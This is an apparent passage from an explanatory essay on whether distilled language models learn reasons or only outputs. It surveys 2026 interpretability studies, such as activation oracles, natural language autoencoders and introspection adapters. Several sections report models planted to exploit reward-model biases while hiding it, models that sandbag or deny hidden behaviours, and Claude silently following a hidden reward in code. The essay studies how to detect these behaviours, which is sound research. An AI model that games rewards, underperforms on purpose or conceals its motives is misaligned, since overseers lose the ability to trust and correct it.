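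Even failing with a false hint doesn't necessarily show that a student learned only the outputs. If the earlier clerk was right in every training case, trusting the note is sensible, and a new employee might do the same. Results are even more ambiguous when the instruction is falsified. If the shop's prompt now reads "Refuse refunds for faulty goods", a student that refuses may have kept the original reason and be following the new instruction.

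### Change the kind of question

The shop can already detect the photo rule. To distinguish the fault rule from entitlement, it needs cases such as the customer who received a toaster instead of a kettle. A student that approves this refund has gone beyond the instruction. It may have learned the principle from the training cases, or it may have known about wrong deliveries before training, so the comparison copy matters here too.

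Failure can also have several causes. A new question may be harder than the old ones, or unfamiliar in a way that has nothing to do with the reason. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, deal with part of this problem by changing one thing at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems, then tested it on the same problems in another programming language, on the same problems with a new story, and on different problems. To make the comparison fair, they chose versions of the model that had learned the training problems about equally well. These are the percentages solved on the first attempt:

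| Test | Before training | Trained on written solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, in Python | 26 | 69 | 71 |
| Same problems, in C++ | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Same problems, new story | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Different problems, same category | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Unrelated problems | 22 | 20 | 34 |

The written solutions included reasoning as well as code, but they didn't help at all when the story changed, even though the same algorithm would have passed the same tests. A model that had learned why the algorithm worked should have kept some of the benefit. The benefits of reinforcement learning carried over further. Adding hints to it made the model fit the training problems faster but perform worse on more distant ones, so a method can look better on the removal test and worse on this one.

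Changing only the wording can be revealing too. In one comparison, Skianis and Likas used context distillation to teach a small student model six simple tasks, such as naming capitals, from prompts that put each question after "Input:" and the answer after "Output:". The student scored 88% on new questions in that format, but 62% when the labels were "Q:" and "A:". The original model, with 16 examples in its prompt, scored 89% with either set of labels. The student's ability was therefore partly tied to the labels. But "Q: France" doesn't ask for a capital, so a student that knows the rule might not realize that it applies.

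### Removing a lesson from one decision

Counterfactual distillation has done better on changed questions. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent review an attempt at a task, identify a bad decision and write a short lesson about it. They returned the agent to that decision with the lesson in its prompt and recorded its new choice. Then they trained the agent to make the new choice in the original situation, without the lesson.

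Agents solved more test cases when the lesson was deleted from their training prompts. In an online shopping task, agents trained with the lesson deleted succeeded at least once in 128 attempts on 89.2% of test cases, compared with 84.8% for agents trained with it in the prompt. In Sokoban, the figures were 78.4% and 72.0%. The test prompts contained no lessons in either task, so the agents trained without them were tested in the conditions they had trained for.

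To change the kind of question, Ge and colleagues trained models on competitive programming and tested them on MBPP, a separate set of programming problems. These are the percentages solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

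The table supports the claim that the new training did no damage and may have helped a little, which is weaker than the researchers' suggestion that their method teaches "fundamental reflective agency" instead of shortcuts specific to one dataset. Allowing 128 attempts also favors models that try many different things. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. On the competitive programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved more within 128 attempts after counterfactual distillation than after reinforcement learning alone (47.9% against 37.0%), but fewer on the first attempt (17.1% against 20.5%). An agent that had learned why its earlier decisions were wrong should usually do better on the first attempt.

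### Teachers that already know the answer

A student model can also lose abilities when its teacher has too much information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length before answering. Each model learned from a copy of itself that was given the full solution to every training problem. All five got worse at competition mathematics, losing up to 17% of their original scores.

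With one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, they varied the teacher to find out what did the damage:

| Teacher | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.2 |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8 |

Training with the larger teacher helped only when the teacher could not see the solution, so neither the student's short training responses nor its learning from its own writing can fully explain the loss.

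The damage showed only in tests that allowed long responses. When Kaur and colleagues limited responses to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They did worse at around 32,000 tokens, where the original models gained most from extra thinking. A developer who tested only short responses would have concluded that the training had worked.

A teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check its work. In one correct response, the student wrote "but" to begin questioning a step, and the informed teacher assigned that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Training makes the student less likely to use such words. After Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger informed teacher, its use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The student had learned to write with the teacher's confidence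 but without the solution that justified it. Kaur and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the lost hesitation caused the lower scores.

The type of scaffold seems to matter. Teachers that saw only the final answer did less harm than those that saw the full solution. In *When Context Returns*, the scaffold for mathematics was general advice, such as identifying the type of problem first. A student can learn such advice once because, unlike a solution, it doesn't change with every problem. With this scaffold, the same Qwen3-1.7B improved slightly on a different test, from 60.6% to 61.7%.

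Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, found a way to separate what the solution teaches from how it changes the teacher's manner. They used two copies of the model as teachers and gave one a correct solution and the other an incorrect one. Both became more concise and confident. For each token $y_t$ that the student wrote, the training signal was

$$\frac12\ln\frac{p_+(y_t)}{p_-(y_t)},$$

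where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities from the teachers with the correct and incorrect solutions. If both teachers dislike "wait" equally, the ratio is 1 and the student has no reason to stop writing it. In one experiment, learning only from the teacher with the correct solution raised accuracy on the training problems but not on six other math tests, while the student's responses got shorter. Learning from the difference between the two teachers improved both.

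## Could interpretability show whether a large model learned a principle?

Interpretability could give good evidence that a large model uses a particular principle, if researchers decide in advance what else it might be using. Several tools can now read or change parts of a model's internal activity, but researchers have mostly tested them on secrets and odd habits planted in models, and a principle is harder to recognize.

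The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Why a principle is harder to find than a carried digit

When Bai and colleagues probed their multiplication network, they could calculate the correct running quantity for each column and check whether the probe recovered it. Researchers can't calculate a correct value for entitlement in the same way. Two managers could agree on every refund and still disagree about whether the buyer's entitlement comes from the law, the price paid or a promise the shop made. A researcher who wants to train a probe for entitlement has to label the cases first, and the labels will reflect someone's view of what entitlement is.

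Even a long record of decisions can fit several principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attempt to use people's choices between chatbot replies to find principles that would predict those choices. Principles proposed by a DeepSeek model predicted 65.7% of new choices and those proposed by GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer either set. The DeepSeek set emphasized understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the GPT-4o-mini set emphasized inviting the user to say more and avoiding repetition.

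Internal evidence can help because two rules that lead to the same decisions may depend on different information along the way.

### A test for the refund shop

A researcher could start by drawing the rival explanations of the shop student's decisions as causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that changing the first thing changes the second:

$$\text{photo}\rightarrow\text{decision}$$
$$\text{fault}\rightarrow\text{decision}$$
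$$\{\text{fault, wrong item, known defect}\}\rightarrow\text{entitled}\rightarrow\text{decision}$$

The test then has five steps:

1. Write 400 new requests, 100 for each combination of faulty or sound and photo or no photo. In the original cases photos always went with faults, so a probe trained on them could pass as a fault detector by reading the photo.
2. Find a direction in the prompted teacher's hidden states that separates faulty items from sound ones, and check that changing it changes the teacher's decisions.
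3. Look for the same signal in the student, without the prompt. If the teacher's direction doesn't work there, train a new probe.
4. Swap the signal between cases and measure the change in approvals. Do the same for "photo attached", and compare both with a random change of the same size.
5. Repeat the swaps on unfamiliar requests, such as complaints about software or concert tickets.

The second step checks the method. If the swap doesn't affect a teacher that clearly applies the instruction, the researcher has probably missed the signal, and finding no effect in the student would be weak evidence that it hadn't learned the principle.

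For the swap, let $w$ be a direction of length 1, $h$ the hidden state for a sound kettle and $h_s$ the state at the same point for a leaking one. The researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+(w\cdot h_s-w\cdot h)\,w.$$

If the fault signal $w\cdot h$ is 0.2 for the intact kettle and 3.1 for the leaking one, the swap adds 2.9 along $w$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

The table gives some possible results, in percentage-point changes in the approval rate, for requests that the student normally refuses. All the numbers are invented.

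| "Faulty" swapped in | "Photo" swapped in | "Faulty" swapped in, unfamiliar requests | What this would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| +80 | +2 | +75 | The student uses the fault |
| +3 | +82 | +2 | The student uses the photo |
| +40 | +38 | +35 | The student uses both |
| +78 | +4 | +10 | The student uses the fault only in familiar requests |
| +2 | +3 | +1 | The student uses something else, or the researcher found the wrong signals |

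The first row counts against the photo rule, but it fits both of the other diagrams. To tell those two apart, the researcher needs to find a later signal that tracks whether the customer is entitled to a refund. It should be high for the customer who ordered a kettle and received a toaster. It should be low for the buyer who knew about the dent, and for someone who changed their mind and got a goodwill refund from a manager. The student should approve the goodwill refund, so a signal that is high in that case probably represents approval rather than entitlement.

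The researcher could then take the signal's value from an ordinary kettle with no fault and put it into the toaster case. If the student stops approving the refund, its decision about the toaster depends on a signal it also uses for faults. That would be good evidence that the student had learned something like a principle, but only for the kinds of case the researcher tried.

### Comparing a model before and after training

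A researcher who doesn't know which signals to test can look for what training changed. The researcher runs the original model and the student on the same text and subtracts one hidden state from the other. Anything both models represent in the same way, such as the fact that the message mentions a leak, cancels out.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of interpreting these differences on six models trained to give bad medical advice, recommend risky investments or encourage dangerous stunts in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, because very narrow training can leave traces that are unrealistically easy to read. An AI investigator scored about 2 out of 5 with either method, which meant it could identify the subject of the training. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, and most of these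 models behaved normally outside their subject.

The researchers had altered all six models, so the scores don't measure how often the methods would wrongly flag a normal one. At this level of success, the methods would show the shop that the student had trained on refunds, which the shop already knows.

### Questions about internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert recorded states at placeholder positions in the oracle's network and add a question in plain English. They trained it on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of the text around a recorded state.

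They tested the oracle on models with known secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In a third test, models had learned facts about invented people, such as their favorite food, and the oracle had to recover a fact from the model's activity in response to the person's name. It succeeded about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

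The oracle often gives wrong answers. The researchers didn't train it to express uncertainty, and it often answers even when its confidence is low. An oracle that always names a word and is right 21% of the time is wrong 79% of the time.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem. An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and answer from that text. Suppose a researcher gives it the shop student's activity and asks whether the item is faulty. The oracle could work out that the message mentioned a leak and answer yes, even if the student had decided by looking for a photo. The test with invented people avoids this problem because the text contained only a name.

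### Turning activity into text and back

A direct question can also suggest its own answer. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing a hidden state without being asked about anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns a hidden state $h$ into a written description $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

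$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, so the researchers also used tests with known answers. On one classification test, a grader using the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly 83% of the time before the main training and 86% after it. A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. This version had read descriptions of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and had learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding this. For example, it might put chocolate in a recipe because it had read that reward models like chocolate. AI investigators with the autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the model's training data.

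This is close to finding a reason instead of a behavior. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from knowledge of the biases in its own weights instead of from the hidden state. The descriptions also depended on which layer was read. Just before the middle of the network, they mentioned reward models. Two-thirds of the way through, they often mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

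The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't reduce them. Broad themes are more reliable than details. The researchers also used the descriptions to detect when Claude suspected it was being tested, and checked this method on 50 ordinary coding sessions. The method flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed a consideration inside the model, which is the closest they came to the swap test. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its hidden states mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference between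 them to Claude's activity at one point in the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the reward influenced the choice. But Claude's behavior on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Training a model to report what it learned

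A model might also describe its own training with help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks. In most cases the original model wrote the training text under a system prompt that described the behavior, which is close to context distillation. The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter on many of these copies so that each would describe its own behavior when the adapter was attached.

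They tested the adapter on 56 other models, which had hidden behaviors and had been trained to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right.

The false positives are a serious weakness. When the researchers attached an adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of responses described behavior of this kind. So did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't underperform. If a model was equally likely to belong to either group, one such response would raise the probability that it was underperforming only to

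$$\frac{0.330}{0.330+0.158}\approx 68\%.$$

Attached to the original Llama model, the adapter often produced descriptions of behaviors from its own training that the model didn't have.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a Llama model with the same planted motive as the altered Claude Haiku. The model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviors, up from 2 without the adapter, but never said that it was trying to please reward models. The adapter had been trained to report one behavior per model, so it hadn't practiced naming a common cause. With the autoencoder, investigators could find the motive but didn't find significantly more of the behaviors. The two experiments used different models and procedures, so they can't be compared directly, but they show that a tool can help uncover some of a model's behaviors without revealing the motive behind them.

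If the adapter led the shop's student to say "I approve refunds when there is a photo", the shop would have a useful lead. If the student instead said that buyers of faulty goods are entitled to refunds, the shop would still need the swap test, because the adapter's training rewarded accurate descriptions of behavior and didn't check the reasons behind it.

### One constant push

Training that seems to teach a general idea may make a very simple change inside the network. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in a range of scenarios, without ever calling that option risky. The model could then identify itself as a risk-taker, so it seemed to have learned what its choices had in common.

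The researchers trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the network's activity at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost all lay along the same line. They then trained a single vector without an adapter and added it to the model's activity just before each answer, which worked as well as the adapter. In a version trained to choose safe options, the direction they extracted from the adapter was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

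They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of risk and that training only strengthened it. The same could happen in the refund shop. Suppose the original model's log-odds of approving a refund are 0 for faulty goods and −3 for sound ones, so it approves 50% of refunds for faulty goods and 5% for sound ones. Adding 2 to the log-odds in every case raises those figures to 88% and 27%. The student now approves most refunds for faulty goods and refuses most of the others, but the original model could already distinguish the two.

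This makes it harder to say whether the student learned reasons or only outputs, because the push could work well in new situations by relying on a distinction the original model already understands. If the original model also recognizes that a wrong delivery deserves a refund, the push might lead the student to approve the toaster case, even though the student didn't learn that reason from the distillation. To check, a researcher could add the push to the original model and see whether its decisions match the student's.

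A constant vector can also produce behavior that depends on the input. In another task, Gemma learned to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector every time gave nearly perfect results on new examples of the task, apparently because it changed which parts of the prompt the network attended to. So the student may still be following a rule even if a researcher finds a constant vector.

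These experiments used one model and narrow tasks, and none involved removing a prompt. They show that a simple change can produce impressive generalization, but not that context distillation or training on a constitution works this way.

### A prompt as a change of weights

Researchers can also calculate a weight change from the prompt itself. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, build on a proof that, within one block of a transformer, a change of weights can exactly reproduce the effect of an instruction. The catch is that each token needs a different change. To get one that works for every token, they average the instruction's effect over $n$ examples:

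$$\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[A(I,x_i)-A(x_i)\big],$$

where $A$ is the output of the attention component with and without the instruction $I$.

An average over inputs can hide an instruction's effect. Suppose the shop's instruction raises some approval signal by 3 for faulty goods and lowers it by 3 for sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore also fit a table of weight changes whose effect depends on the input. If faulty and sound goods already produce different activity in the model, such a table can raise the signal for one and lower it for the other.

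They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. With only ten examples, the altered model matched the prompted model's 100% accuracy at adding and multiplying lists of numbers, but it named 47.6% of capitals correctly, compared with 79.0% for the prompted model. It also learned invented dictionaries of up to 32 entries with at least 91% accuracy, but did significantly worse when the researchers phrased the questions differently.

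The method matches the student's hidden states to those of the prompted teacher, which is a stricter standard than matching its answers. But what the student learned still depended partly on the form of the question. A student whose hidden states resemble the teacher's on familiar requests may therefore fail to apply the teacher's reasons to unfamiliar ones.

### When several explanations still fit

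One objection to the refund test is that looking inside a network may only replace one ambiguity with another. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, so a diagram that fits may not be the only one that does. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same mathematical function five times, and the results were not very similar to each other. The vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the network's activity for the function's real name minus its activity for the code name.

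The shop's student therefore needn't have one correct "entitlement vector", and the teacher's version may not work in it. But the researcher can identify a signal by its effects. If two different vectors make the student approve and refuse the same refunds across the toaster, dented kettle and goodwill cases, they are equivalent in the test. Another explanation could still fit all those cases, so it helps to choose cases where the most plausible explanations predict different decisions.

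Researchers also have to test each student separately, because two shops could train students on the same refunds and get different internal diagrams. Li and colleagues similarly got different values from the same chats about cheese.

A harder problem is that the student may have no single signal for entitlement. It might weigh the fault, the delivery and what the buyer knew separately, and combine them only when it decides. Many careful people may do the same. Failing to find an "entitled" signal would then be evidence against the third diagram as drawn, but only weak evidence that the student lacked the principle.

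### Signals that are readable but unused

A probe may find "faulty" in the hidden states of a student that follows the photo rule, because the customer's message mentions a leak. Similarly, middle entities could be read from Ye and colleagues' network before it could use them.

Better reading tools don't remove this problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate quantities used in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses, but a researcher would still have to change a quantity to learn whether a particular decision depends on it. An earlier post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will affect behavior. These connections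 could help researchers choose which signals to swap first.

Changing a signal is risky because a large enough change may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make Claude end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". To eliminate "rabbit", they had to add a vector at least half as long as the hidden state. The refund test reduces this risk by using values from real requests, although an unusual combination of real values can also disrupt a network.

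A failed swap isn't conclusive either. When the researchers replaced the hidden state directly, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, but Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently did. They had chosen the layer for Haiku using earlier research on where it plans its rhymes.

### The closest studies so far

A short search of research from 2026 found no study that used these tools to test whether a principle drives the decisions of a context-distilled or constitution-trained model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6, whose developer trains its models on a constitution, but they investigated other questions. The researchers who returned prompts to distilled students compared hidden states with and without the prompt, but this comparison doesn't show what those states represent.

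Other studies come close to testing this. *ATLAS* (2026) examines whether training on a constitution leaves internal structure that researchers can find again in other models, but it doesn't attempt to explain the full mechanism. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a distilled version with half as many layers, but that distillation shrank the model and didn't remove a prompt.

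*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) does something like the third step of the refund test. It measures the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a student model before and after distillation. In three model families, training without the usual chat format preserved this direction better than training with it. A preserved direction means that the student still distinguishes the two kinds of request in a similar way, but the distinction may not affect whether it refuses.

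Shenoy and colleagues have released models they trained that would suit a fuller test, including a group that follow simple rules, such as always buying the cheapest home. They removed explicit mentions of the rule from these models' training responses. A researcher could swap the signal for price between two homes and see whether the model changes its choice, then do the same for size or location.
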